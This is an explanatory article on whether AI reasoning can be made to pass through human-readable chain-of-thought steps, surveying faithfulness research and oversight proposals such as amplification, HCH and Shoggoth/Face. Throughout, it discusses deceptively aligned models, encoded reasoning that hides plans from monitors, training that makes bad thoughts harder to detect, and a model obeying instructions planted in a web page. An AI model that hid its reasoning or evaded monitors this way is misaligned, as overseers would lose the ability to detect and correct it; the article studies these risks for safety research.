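# Visible thoughts as an alignment strategy: can AI reasoning be made to pass through steps that humans can read?

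## What visible thoughts are and what is hoped of them

A visible thought is a step in an AI system's reasoning that is written in language people can read and that helps produce the system's output. The idea behind the term is that engineers might be able to make an AI's cognition pass through such steps. If they can, people could follow how a system arrives at a plan while there is still time to stop it. Many proposals for making AI safe assume something like this.

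The claim mostly concerns large language models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI models trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as writing, translating or summarising. Each is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called weights. The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the tokens through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token, which the software adds to the text before running the network again. People can read the tokens, but a forward pass itself is only arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which nobody can simply read as sentences.

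A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before it gives an answer or takes an action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, describes this text as a working memory. In the transformer, the network design used in nearly all leading systems, a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through a written token. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at some point. This makes the chain of thought a candidate for visible thoughts, because the text can be part of the reasoning and not just a commentary on it.

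Developers now train many models specifically to reason in this way. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, in which case training shapes the chain of thought only through its contribution to that answer, much as it shapes the numbers inside the network.

Concern about deceptive alignment makes the idea urgent. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training and testing because doing so serves a goal its developers would reject, and it behaves differently once circumstances allow. Anyone who judges such a model by its outputs alone will mistake it for an aligned one. Any detectable difference lies in how the model arrives at those outputs.

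In 2021, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a project to collect written human thoughts as training data, and described two hopes for visible thoughts. The first, inspection, is that people could read an AI's thoughts well enough to catch early signs of deception. The second, imitation, is that an AI's thoughts could resemble human ones at each step, so that developers could train them against the thoughts of actual people. Soares wrote that he personally did not have much hope in either kind of plan, but he wanted evidence on whether modern systems could "factor their cognition through human-interpretable visible intermediates". An intermediate is anything a system produces on the way from its input to its output.

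Inspection requires only that the text reveal misbehavior. A model about to tamper with its task may write "Let's sabotage", and Korbak and colleagues report that models have often been about that explicit. Imitation is more ambitious because it aims to change how the system reasons, and it needs records of human thinking to train on. The two aims can also conflict. If training does not directly reward or penalize the chain of thought, the chain may contain things that training discourages in the outputs, such as an intent to misbehave, which inspectors want to find. Korbak and colleagues warn that training the thoughts directly might make them a less faithful account of how the model decides, though they allow that it might also make the model reason more safely.

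### Factoring an output through text

Soares's word "factor" has an exact counterpart in probability. Write x for the input, t for the thought and y for the output. Any system that writes a thought and then an output obeys the following rule:

p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

In words: the probability of this thought and this output, given the input, is the probability of the thought given the input, times the probability of the output given the input and the thought together. This holds of every such system, so it guarantees nothing. A system factors its output through the text when x drops out of the last term:

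p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | t)

The input x affects the output y only through the thought t, so once t is fixed, x has no further effect on y. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) use this condition to define a faithful chain of thought, and they call any direct influence of the input on the output a shortcut. More generally, faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reports what actually produced the answer.

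In an ordinary language model, the reasoning can bypass the visible thought. The model still processes the question while writing its answer, so the answer can draw on the question directly. How much this happens has to be measured, and it may vary from one question to the next.

Engineers can force a model to rely on its chain of thought. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) deleted the question before the model wrote its answer, so that it had to answer from its chain of thought alone, and used reinforcement learning to make it good at this. On a set of school mathematics problems, training raised the model's accuracy from 19.6% to 57.1%, while a comparison model that kept the question reached 63.3%. The average gap between the two approaches over five sets of tasks was between three and four percentage points, but on a broad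 multiple-choice exam it was about 13 points, which is a lot of accuracy to lose for a property that users do not notice. The models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

A subtler problem is that a developer usually has the correct answer to train on but no single correct thought. Wang and colleagues point out that if the text must determine the answer from the start of training, it may degenerate, for instance into a line that just states the answer. Their method keeps the question in place and instead blocks the answer tokens from drawing on the question tokens inside the network. The answer can still draw on the internal numbers that the network computed while writing the thought with the question available, so it may use information about the question that isn't in the words. Wang and colleagues count this as passing through the chain of thought, which is fair for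 their purposes, but a human reader sees only the words.

### Three requirements

Suppose a reviewer reads the visible thoughts t to decide whether to let the output y go ahead. This protects someone only if she can read t, y depends on t, and t contains what matters for safety. If y doesn't depend on t, what she reads has no bearing on what will happen. She may also approve y based on an accurate but incomplete account if t omits something that matters for safety.

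The strict formula helps make the output depend on the thought, t, because the input can affect the output only through t. An output that responds to the input at all must therefore respond to t. People in the field call such text load-bearing, meaning that changing it changes the output.

The text t may still be illegible, because a model could in principle write it in a private code that only that model can use. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "encoded reasoning" for text whose usefulness depends on conventions beyond its normal meaning, such as a codebook or a pattern in the punctuation. A model can depend fully on such text to reach its answer even though the text is useless to a reviewer. The reason to expect legible text is that language models learn from human writing and so tend to use words roughly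 as people do. Viteri and colleagues found some support for this. Chains of thought from one of their trained models also helped other models to answer, including GPT-2, an old and weak model that they consider incapable of decoding a sophisticated cipher. This is decent evidence about small models trained with a penalty for straying from ordinary text, but it does not settle what much stronger models would do.

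The formula also does not guarantee what the written thought will contain. Both of its terms depend on the network's weights, which the notation omits because they are constant. A disposition stored in the weights can influence both the thought and the output without appearing in the thought. Liu and colleagues describe a related failure, internalised reasoning, in which the model reasons using the forward passes it gets by writing tokens but does not express that reasoning in the tokens. They note that researchers have so far shown this only in models heavily trained to do it. Coverage is the usual name for whether the written reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Safety may not require complete coverage, since a person can spot a plan to deceive without seeing every arithmetical step, but it does require that the omitted steps be harmless.

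### A worked example

A thought that looks sensible can still fail, as an invented case shows. A manager asks a model to choose between two suppliers. Alder is cheaper, Birch delivers faster, and the manager mentions in passing that Alder's director is an old friend. The model writes that the order is not urgent, so price should decide, and that Alder is cheaper. It then recommends Alder with a probability of 0.96.

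An experimenter now rewrites the thought to say that the order is urgent, that speed should decide and that Birch is the better choice, and lets the model finish from there. She also tries both the original and the rewritten thought with the remark about the friend deleted from the prompt. The probabilities that the model recommends Alder are as follows.

| | Thought favours Alder on price | Thought favours Birch on speed |
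|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the remark | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Prompt without the remark | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Reversing the argument in the thought moves the output by 0.03, while deleting a remark that the thought never mentions moves it by 0.55. The thought is readable, but it has little effect on the output and omits the remark, which the reviewer would have wanted to know about.

In a strictly factored system, the two rows would be identical. The chance of recommending Alder might be 0.96 with the thought that favours Alder and 0.06 with the thought that favours Birch, whatever the prompt. That is much better, but the remark could still influence the recommendation by changing which thought the model writes. Suppose it raises the chance of the thought about price from 40% to 90%. The overall chance of recommending Alder is then 0.4 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.42 without the remark and 0.9 × 0.96 +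 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.87 with it. The friendship has roughly doubled Alder's chances entirely through its effect on the text, even though the stated reason is still price.

Real models have produced the pattern in the table. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 add long numbers step by step, then replaced digits in its working at random. Accuracy barely moved, from 78.2% to 76.4%. When they left the working alone and put a wrong suggested answer into the instruction, accuracy fell to 22.8%. On school word problems, random numbers in the working lowered the same model's accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while the wrong suggestion made no real difference. Bao and colleagues describe the word problems as a causal chain, from question to reasoning to answer, and the additions as a common cause, in which the question drives the working and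 the answer separately. On other tasks, the question affected the answer both directly and through the working. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and these percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the contrast shows that whether a model's answer depends on its visible reasoning can vary with the task.

### Thoughts and explanations

In the additions, the working looks as if it produced the sum, but evidently it did not. Soares had already distinguished visible thoughts, which play an active part in constructing the output, from explanations, which account for an output that the system reached by other means. This distinction is the one that matters for safety, although Soares is not entirely consistent about it and elsewhere in his announcement calls the same intermediates "explanations for their behavior".

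Only text written before an output can help to produce it, but even that text may not have helped. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "post-hoc reasoning" for cases in which the answer is determined before the chain of thought begins. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers, could predict the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing those numbers in the direction the probe had found shifted the answer far more than equally large pushes at right angles to it.

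The obvious way to tell the two apart is to alter the text and see whether the answer changes, as in the supplier example. If it does, pure rationalisation is less likely, but the test has limits here too. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that the model may still be using other routes as well, and may not have put all the relevant computation into words.

A single chain of thought can also contain both steps that affect the answer and later steps that don't. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely a model was to give its final answer after each step of its reasoning. The model typically went through a few unstable guesses and then settled on an answer, often within one step and well before the reasoning ended. The remaining steps didn't change the answer's probability, and stopping before them shortened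 the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. A reviewer who gives every line equal weight will therefore spend much of her time on steps that didn't affect the answer.

An explanation written after the fact can still be correct and useful. If a model reaches a theorem through reasoning no one can read and then writes out a valid proof, a mathematician can check the proof without knowing how the model found it. But a reviewer looking for deception wants to know how the model reached its answer, and its later account could itself be deceptive.

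## Alignment proposals that depend on readable thoughts

Plans that rely on readable reasoning are older than the language models that now write much of it. The earliest plans date from 2016 to 2018, when researchers could not expect a machine to write out a sensible argument, and they take many of their readable steps from people. Proposals from 2022 onwards take the steps from the model itself. Every plan requires a person to be able to read something, whether a question, a report, a network's internals or a chain of thought, but some plans depend on this much less than others.

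Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared many of these plans and judged each by four criteria:

- **Outer alignment:** whether the training objective is a good one. If a model really tried to achieve it, would its developers like that model?
- **Inner alignment:** whether training will produce a model that tries to achieve the objective at all, and not one with some other goal that happens to score well.
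- **Training competitiveness:** whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could afford the procedure without throwing the lead away.
- **Performance competitiveness:** whether the finished system could do the work that people want advanced AI to do.

Proposals call for readable thoughts mainly to address failures of inner alignment, such as deceptive alignment. The list includes the two competitiveness criteria because developers probably won't adopt a safe method that leaves them far behind competitors.

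### Amplification

Some questions are too hard for a person to answer, or even to judge someone else's answer. Paul Christiano developed amplification as a way to train an AI on such questions. A person splits the hard question into easier ones, copies of the AI answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the AI to match the combined result and repeat the process with the improved AI.

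*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described a version with four processes that run at the same time. H stands for the person and X for the AI.

1. H receives a question, writes a sub-question that would help her, and gets an answer to it from a copy of X. After a fixed number of such rounds she answers the original question. The software stores the whole exchange.
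2. Developers train a second model, H′, to predict H's decisions in these records, meaning the sub-questions she asked and the final answers she gave.
3. H′ takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
4. Developers train X to produce those final answers directly from the questions.

At the start X answers at random, so H is in effect working alone, and X learns to copy the simple answers she can give unaided. She can then use those simple answers to deal with slightly harder questions, and X learns these too. If Amplify(X) stands for H working with copies of X, training pushes each version of X towards the amplified form of the version before:

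Xₙ₊₁ ≈ Amplify(Xₙ)

Progress continues as long as Amplify(X) is better than X, even by a small margin. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, Christiano and colleagues still count that as a useful training signal.

The need for readable thoughts arises in the first process, where H has to understand the sub-answers to combine them into an answer. If X replied in a form she couldn't follow, she would be working alone, and X would never get past what one person can do unaided. The combined system's answer depends on the sub-questions and sub-answers, so they are its visible thoughts in the full sense.

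They are not the thoughts of X, however. The fourth process trains X on questions and final answers only, so X never has to reproduce the steps in between. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that training discards the decomposition and that the finished model may solve the problem in a totally different way. They consider this important to the method, because solving an interesting problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole. But it means that amplification on its own does nothing to make the finished model's reasoning readable.

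### One question worked through

Christiano and colleagues sketch how amplification might compare two designs for a city's public transit system. Unaided human judgement may be poor here, and it takes about ten years to find out how a design turns out. A person in charge of the question would split it into parts, which other people could split again. Some of the resulting sub-questions follow.

| Question in front of the person | Sub-questions she would see |
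|---|---|
| Which design is better? | How useful is each? What does each cost in total? What risks or possible problems does each have? |
| What does each cost in total? | What are the non-financial costs? What will construction cost? What will maintenance cost over time? How should immediate costs weigh against distant ones? |
| What will construction cost? | What did comparable projects cost? How does this project differ from them, and how would that change the cost? |

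Suppose one design uses trams and the other buses, and copies of X return three answers to the person at the top: the trams would carry 20% more passengers at rush hour, cost £300 million more over thirty years, and cross a flood plain. She must decide whether the extra passengers are worth the money and the risk. That is partly a value judgement, so no calculation can settle it for her. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn such judgements from her along with the facts.

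She reads three sub-questions and three answers, but does not see how X arrived at £300 million. In their outline, the three top questions lead to seven narrower ones and those to seventeen narrower still, but training splits questions only one step at a time. The copy of X that handled the cost question answered it directly, having learned from earlier sessions in which H or H′ split questions of that kind. If she asked where the figure came from, she would get another answer from X. In most sessions no person is present, because H′ has taken over the splitting, although somebody could still read the exchange afterwards.

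After training, a user can ask X the original question and get "trams" or "buses" without any sub-questions. The paper's experiments did not test whether people can split questions like this one well enough, because a hand-written program did the splitting.

### A person consulting copies of herself

Repeating amplification until nothing more changes gives an X that satisfies X = Amplify(X). Christiano described this limiting case before the training method was published, in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a post that first appeared in 2016. The post imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

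Readers asked how the recursion could end. If Hugh passes every question on, no copy answers anything. The recursion ends if each copy answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller questions, until they are easy to answer. Christiano agreed that without some such rule the definition has more than one solution, and that someone would need to rule out a bad one. One reader gave the example of an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer.

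Another reader asked what a limited version could do if it had ten levels and each person thought for a day and put ten questions to the level below. That comes to 1,111,111,111 days of thought, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that this might be roughly enough to start without calculus and arrive at general relativity, though he added that most people were less optimistic.

In HCH, every thought belongs to a person, and every exchange between copies is a question or answer that a person wrote, which makes HCH attractive for outer alignment. Hubinger explains that imitative amplification, in which X learns to imitate Amplify(X), would reach HCH with unlimited data, model size and training time. Since HCH contains only people, and developers can influence what those people do, it should be possible to ensure that all the optimisation comes from them. The outcome still depends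 heavily on who the people are and what policy they follow, because they could carry out a bad policy by accident or on purpose.

Performance competitiveness then depends on whether people can always break a task they can't do into tasks they can. If some tasks need flashes of insight that no tree of questions can reproduce, HCH will fail at them. On training competitiveness, Hubinger expects that imitating human language could be a competitive way to train systems for tasks such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. Christiano defined a version that replaces the perfect machine with a real predictor, an algorithm that predicts what a human would say after consulting the algorithm's own earlier predictions. He suspected that this system would be less capable than the underlying algorithm.

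None of this ensures inner alignment. A network that has learned in training to give HCH's answers may reach them in a very different way from the people in HCH, and reading those people's thoughts won't show whether it does.

### Recursive reward modelling

Judging a result is often easier than producing one, and recursive reward modelling relies on this. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) starts with ordinary reward modelling, in which a user gives feedback on what an agent has done, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to score well on the reward model. This method fails when the user can't judge the result, for instance because it is machine code or its effects will take years to appear.

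In the recursive form, the user trains a series of agents. She trains A₁ with her unaided feedback, A₁ then helps her evaluate the work of A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. Each helper's task has to be narrower and simpler than the one it helps her judge. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a fantasy novel. Reading and assessing every attempt would take the user far too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. She uses their reports to rate the novel.

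So the basic method requires only that the user be able to read the reports. She doesn't have to see how the novelist agent works. Leike and colleagues also let her give feedback on the reasoning behind an outcome, but they warn that this may be difficult in practice if the agent is not very interpretable. Of the proposals here, this one depends least on visible thoughts.

However, alignment then depends on the evaluation being complete. If no helper checks some aspect of the work, the new agent might optimise that aspect in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and a second agent look for what the proposal omits. They also leave open whether a helper's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next agent. Nobody has yet established a bound on these errors. If developers could keep them within bounds, they could argue by induction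 that every agent in the series is aligned, because the user's feedback aligns A₁ and each aligned helper leads to an aligned successor.

Two other ideas in the same paper depend much more on readable thoughts. One is to divide an agent into a plan generator and a plan executor. The generator writes a plan that people can read, and the user can approve it before the executor carries it out. The plan could be as general as a business plan or as detailed as a recipe. This gives the user a chance to stop a bad plan, as long as the plan includes the parts she would object to and the executor follows it.

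The other idea is to train a model to imitate an expert's reasoning, including steps that the expert would normally leave unstated. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, the model would ask for the population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage, and then multiply. This is very close to the imitation hope that Soares described three years later. Leike and colleagues thought it might give more interpretable and trustworthy agents than recursive reward modelling, but doubted that it would be economically competitive. They also noted, in discussing imitation more generally, that intuition and planning often leave little trace in people's actions, which would make them hard to learn from records of those actions.

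Hubinger finds the outer alignment of recursive reward modelling harder to assess than that of imitative amplification. The limiting case of recursive reward modelling is a tree that contains trained models as well as people, and those models might be deceptive. It looks better on the competitiveness criteria, because it needs people to give feedback but not to demonstrate the task, and its agents can use ideas that no human would have had. Hubinger thinks using such ideas could also be dangerous.

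This method still requires readable thoughts for inner alignment. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes the inner problem as how effectively a person can use transparency tools to prevent deceptive or disastrous behaviour. The person would have to do this for both the reward model and the agent.

### Oversight during training

A transparency tool turns some of a network's internal numbers into something a person can interpret. All eleven of Hubinger's proposals include such tools or an overseer who would use them. The thoughts here are not written in language, so a person needs the tools to make them readable. If the tools fail to do so, the person has little evidence about the model except its behaviour.

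The simplest proposal is to train a model, inspect it, and start again if the inspection finds a problem. Hubinger thinks this could plausibly catch a model that has learned a crude substitute for the intended goal. He thinks it is unlikely to catch a deceptive model, because tools that work on ordinary models may fail on one that is trying to trick them.

He therefore considers inspecting the model during training instead. Under intermittent oversight, whenever developers update the system that the model is learning to imitate, a person and an earlier version of the model together check the current model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. The inspections have to be frequent enough to find deception as it first appears, because a deceptive model might start to hide the evidence. This overseer is always at least as strong as the systems the model learned to imitate. But the model could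 become stronger than those systems, and even an overseer stronger than the model will fail if hiding deception is easier than finding it.

Relaxed adversarial training makes the overseer's verdict part of the training signal. For amplification, the quantity that training tries to reduce looks roughly like this, where λ sets how much weight the verdict has:

loss = distance from the amplified system's answers + λ · (probability of catastrophe, as the overseer judges it)

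Training may push the model away from deception from the beginning, so that nobody has to detect it later, but it could instead produce obscure internals that satisfy the overseer without being safe. Korbak and colleagues warn of much the same risk from training directly on the chain of thought.

Hubinger suggests that the overseer might check for myopia, because it should be easier to verify than the absence of deception. A myopic model, in his sense, chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and ignores the output's consequences. This kind of deception benefits a model only later, so a myopic model would not attempt it. An overseer who could confirm that a model was myopic would not need to recognise deceptive thoughts. This approach suits imitative amplification better than recursive reward modelling, where the reward may depend on long-term results.

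Developers may also never get a model they can use if ordinary training doesn't produce models transparent enough to pass the inspection. Readability matters even more in Hubinger's microscope AI, because the network never acts. People use transparency tools to find out what it has learned about its data and then make the decisions themselves, so they would get nothing useful from a network whose internals they couldn't read.

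These plans remained mostly theoretical for some time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) called several of them promising but noted that there had been relatively little empirical work.

### Supervising process

Language models that reasoned in text offered a more direct route, because people could read some of the steps without special tools. In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant called Elicit, argued that developers should supervise a system's process rather than its outcomes. An outcome-based system learns from final results, through training that adjusts all its parts together. A process-based system consists of steps that people can understand, and they supervise those steps directly.

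Their example is a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. She clarifies what kind of iron she means and what benefit she hopes for, then searches for studies. For each study she asks whether it addresses her question, whether its participants were similar to her, whether it was a randomised trial or an analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. She discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest, or relaxes the question if none remain. To build a system that works this way, developers collect human demonstrations of each step, or feedback on it, and train a model to do each step. The system can also split the task into steps itself, since developers can supervise that in the same way.

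Each step must therefore make sense by itself. If people can't tell what a step is for, they can't demonstrate or judge it, and developers can train only on the final result. For many important questions, such as thirty-year forecasts, that result isn't available in time to train on. Where results are available, Ought worries that a capable system will find ways to score well without doing the task well, for instance by tampering with the sensors that measure the result. Stuhlmüller and Byun call process supervision "safety by construction" because people trust the answer based on how the system reached it.

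Giving a system's parts readable labels does not ensure that they do what their labels describe. MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned Go, chess and shogi, has a component that appears to model the game by predicting the next state from the current state and a move. But training optimised all of MuZero's networks together for reward, so this component need not represent anything a person would recognise as the state of a game. Similarly, if developers began to adjust all the steps of a literature-review system for user approval, the step named "assess risk of bias" might gradually come to do something else.

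Under Hubinger's criteria, the argument for process supervision on outer alignment is that there is no outcome measure to game. The argument on inner alignment is more modest: the method limits how much computation nobody can interpret, and so how much a model could hide. Training competitiveness is the weak point. Ought concedes that developers could almost always improve any single measure by training the whole system for it, and that systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones in vision and language processing. In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun thought it was still unclear whether process-based or outcome-based systems would prevail. Reasoning models whose reward usually depends only on the final answer are now common, and they are much closer to outcome-based systems than to process-based ones.

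### Externalized reasoning oversight

Tamera Lanham's proposal, also from 2022, starts from a model that already writes out its reasoning. Developers would make a language model think out loud and then oversee the thinking as well as the answer. The plan has three parts:

1. Devise tests of whether a model's reasoning is authentic, which means that reasoning the developers disapprove of could not go undetected.
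2. Create models that pass the tests.
3. Oversee the reasoning of those models, either by blocking outputs that rest on unacceptable reasoning or by training the models to reason acceptably.

Authentic reasoning has to be legible, complete and causally responsible for the conclusion. Without these properties, a reader could miss a plan to deceive because it is written in a private code within apparently innocent text, because it is left out of the text, or because the text is a harmless story with no effect on what the model does. Lanham admitted that her early tests gave only qualitative evidence and were far from foolproof. She later worked on the testing problem at Anthropic with Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

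Lanham suggested two ways to make models depend on their written reasoning. Developers could give a model fewer layers, so that it can do less step-by-step work in a single forward pass and must do more of it in the text. Or they could train a second network to predict the final answer from the model's activations while it is still reasoning, and train the model to make those predictions fail. The shallower model would lose some ability, and the design would fail on performance competitiveness unless the extra written reasoning made up for the loss.

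A simpler program could oversee the reasoning by scanning it as the model writes it and stopping an action before it happens. The developers could also use people's approval of the reasoning as a reward. Lanham was wary of this because it might teach a model to obscure its reasoning or hide messages in it. She did not present the plan as a complete answer to alignment. It is meant to catch reasoning that people would disapprove of, so it mainly serves inner alignment. It could miss a harmful objective that the model never has to reason about explicitly.

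### Separating the reasoner from the presenter

In a chatbot that reasons before it replies, one network usually writes both the private reasoning and the public answer, so training that rewards polite or reassuring answers might also change the reasoning it writes. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed giving the two jobs to different models. He called the reasoning model the Shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and the presenting model the Face.

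The Shoggoth receives the user's question and writes a chain of thought. A third component, the paraphraser, rewords it, and the Face reads the new version and writes the answer that the user sees. In training, the evaluators score the answer without looking at the chain of thought. If they happen to reward flattery or evasion, the Face can learn to flatter or evade, and training puts less pressure on the Shoggoth to make its reasoning look respectable. The paraphraser makes a private code less useful, because a pattern in word choice is unlikely to survive rewording.

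Developers must be able to read the text that the Shoggoth passes to the Face, because they inspect it for signs of misbehaviour. If they can't understand it, they gain nothing from separating the Shoggoth and the Face. They also gain little if the Face can ignore the text and work out its own answer. As with Lanham's plan, the main benefit is to inner alignment. The outer alignment problem remains because evaluators can still reward the wrong answers, and running extra models adds some cost.

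Inspecting a model's reasoning is useful only if somebody acts on the findings. The alignment researcher Abram Demski pointed out that large laboratories have a strong financial incentive to do little about worrying results. He leaned towards discouraging labs from exempting the chain of thought from safety training, though with very low confidence. He later posted an updated view after discussing this with Kokotajlo.

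| Proposal | Whose thoughts people read | Inspected or imitated | What must be true of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | The person's sub-questions and the AI's sub-answers, during training | Imitated | The person can split the question, understand the sub-answers and combine them |
| HCH | Those of people, throughout an ideal tree | Imitated | The questions get smaller, and the people follow a safe policy |
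| Recursive reward modelling | The helpers' reports; optionally the agent's own reasoning or plan | Inspected | The reports cover every aspect of the work that matters |
| Oversight during training | The network's, through transparency tools | Inspected; relaxed adversarial training also trains on the verdict | The tools work even on a model that is trying to trick them |
| Process supervision | Those of each component, step by step | Both | Each step makes sense by itself and keeps its meaning during training |
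| Externalized reasoning oversight | The language model's, in its chain of thought | Inspected | They are legible, complete and causally responsible for the conclusion |
| Shoggoth and Face | The Shoggoth's, in its chain of thought | Inspected | They keep their meaning when reworded, and the Face depends on them |

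## Theoretical arguments for and against readable thoughts

Most of these plans were proposed before anyone could test them on a capable reasoning model, so people judged them largely by argument. Experiments have since settled some questions, but not those about systems much smarter than any that exist.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, collected many of the arguments against readable thoughts in *AGI Ruin* (2022). It is a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, to kill everyone. He argues that developers will have to align a dangerously powerful system on the first try, using methods they worked out on weaker ones. He thinks people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. Christiano (2022) replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists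 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He accepted that there may be only one critical try, but expected developers to learn a lot beforehand from experiments and failures.

### Reasons to expect readable reasoning

Language models learn from human writing to use words much as people do, a tendency Korbak and colleagues call the "natural language prior." Later reinforcement learning on final answers gives a model no reason to stay in plain English, and Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on outcomes drifted away from it. People agree that models start with this tendency but disagree about how far later training will move them from it, especially as developers do more such training.

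If the language does stay ordinary, there is an argument that some dangerous reasoning has to appear in it. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. It has three premises:

1. In a transformer, a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the written tokens.
2. The model uses those tokens with roughly their ordinary meanings.
3. The most harmful actions require a series of steps that long.

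If these premises hold, a monitor, usually another AI system that reads the chain of thought, could reliably detect the most harmful actions before they happen. Mathematicians have proved versions of the first premise, but it would not hold for a design that can reason at length in its internal numbers.

The third premise is the weakest. Korbak and colleagues think it likely holds for many severe risks, such as a model copying its own weights out of its developer's control, because these involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. But they leave the question open and note that dangerous actions may need less reasoning as people trust AI systems with more important tasks. For example, an AI with permission to make large payments could make a bad payment without an elaborate plan.

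The premise also has to hold for the harmful part of the reasoning. A model that writes a long program may need the text to work out how the program should function, but only a single step to decide to leave a security hole in it. The text would then contain a lot of real reasoning but no sign of the harmful decision. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

Their other argument is that models have a propensity to write their plans down even when they don't need to. For example, one model that obeyed instructions planted in a web page wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to. This tendency implies only that a monitor will catch some misbehavior that it would otherwise miss.

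A model could lose this habit without any change in what it can do. A penalty on long chains of thought might teach it to skip important steps, or it might learn that somebody reads its reasoning and start to leave things out. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. The difference matters a lot for planning. Developers could rely on necessity until models can do more reasoning internally, but a change in training could remove a propensity at any time.

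### Objections that apply to existing systems

In argument 27, Yudkowsky writes, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He considers a model that developers train against a detector of bad thoughts. His premises are that the detector misses some bad thoughts, that training rewards the model for having fewer thoughts flagged, and that a bad thought can avoid a flag either by becoming better or by becoming harder to recognize. Training therefore pushes toward both. The argument doesn't require the model to be very intelligent or to know that the detector exists.

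The problem is easy to see if one writes the rate of flags as a product:

share of thoughts flagged = share of thoughts that are bad × chance that the detector flags a bad one

Suppose that 10% of a model's thoughts are bad and the detector flags 80% of those. Developers then train the model until the number of flags falls by a factor of ten. The result could be either of two very different models.

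| | Bad thoughts | Chance of flagging a bad thought | Flagged | Bad and missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| After, if the thoughts improved | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| After, if the thoughts became harder to detect | 10% | 8% | 0.8% | 9.2% |

The developers see a flag rate of 0.8% in both cases, but in the second case they miss more than four times as many bad thoughts as before the training.

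Developers can respond by reading the thoughts without training on them, which is mainly how Korbak and colleagues propose to use the chain of thought. This avoids direct pressure on the reasoning, but training on the answers still applies some indirect pressure, which Kokotajlo's separation of the Shoggoth from the Face is meant to reduce. The separation doesn't help with the pressure that arises when developers use the chain of thought to find and fix flaws in their training tasks. Over a series of training runs, this gives an advantage to models that exploit a flaw without mentioning it.

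Christiano replies more generally that Yudkowsky often objects to one way of carrying out a project, such as using interpretability tools for training, and then becomes pessimistic about the whole project. He argues that future researchers will be able to choose the details, so an objection has to cover the best version they might find. This criticism is fair, because the argument shows that both kinds of change lower the flag rate but not which of them training will produce more easily. That disputed premise probably depends on the detector, the task and the amount of training, and experimenters have since tested it.

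A second objection is that many decisions are easier to make than to justify. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse before she can say what she has noticed. If she could act only on reasons she had written down and a colleague had approved, she would work more slowly and have to ignore some correct judgements. The same may be true of AI systems, whose networks are good at combining many weak signals that are tedious or impossible to list. A system can't use such judgements if its outputs must rest on steps that people can follow, so it will be less capable than an unrestricted one. Since developers compete, they will tend to choose the more capable system.

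This has some support. Viteri and colleagues' models lost accuracy when they answered from their written reasoning alone, and Ought concedes that training a whole system for a single measure has an advantage. Christiano considers a related difficulty serious: human-style scientific reasoning, even when AI systems do it, may be much less efficient than letting training find a model of the world that nobody can read.

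However, the performance lost by making AI reason in text varies by field. In mathematics and programming, people already write out most of what matters. A system that controls a fusion reactor would lose much more if it had to explain each adjustment in words. Progress in fields where reasoning is easier to write out might be enough for AI to transform the economy. Writing out reasoning also makes language models better at many tasks, so developers don't currently have to give up performance on hard problems to have models reason in text.

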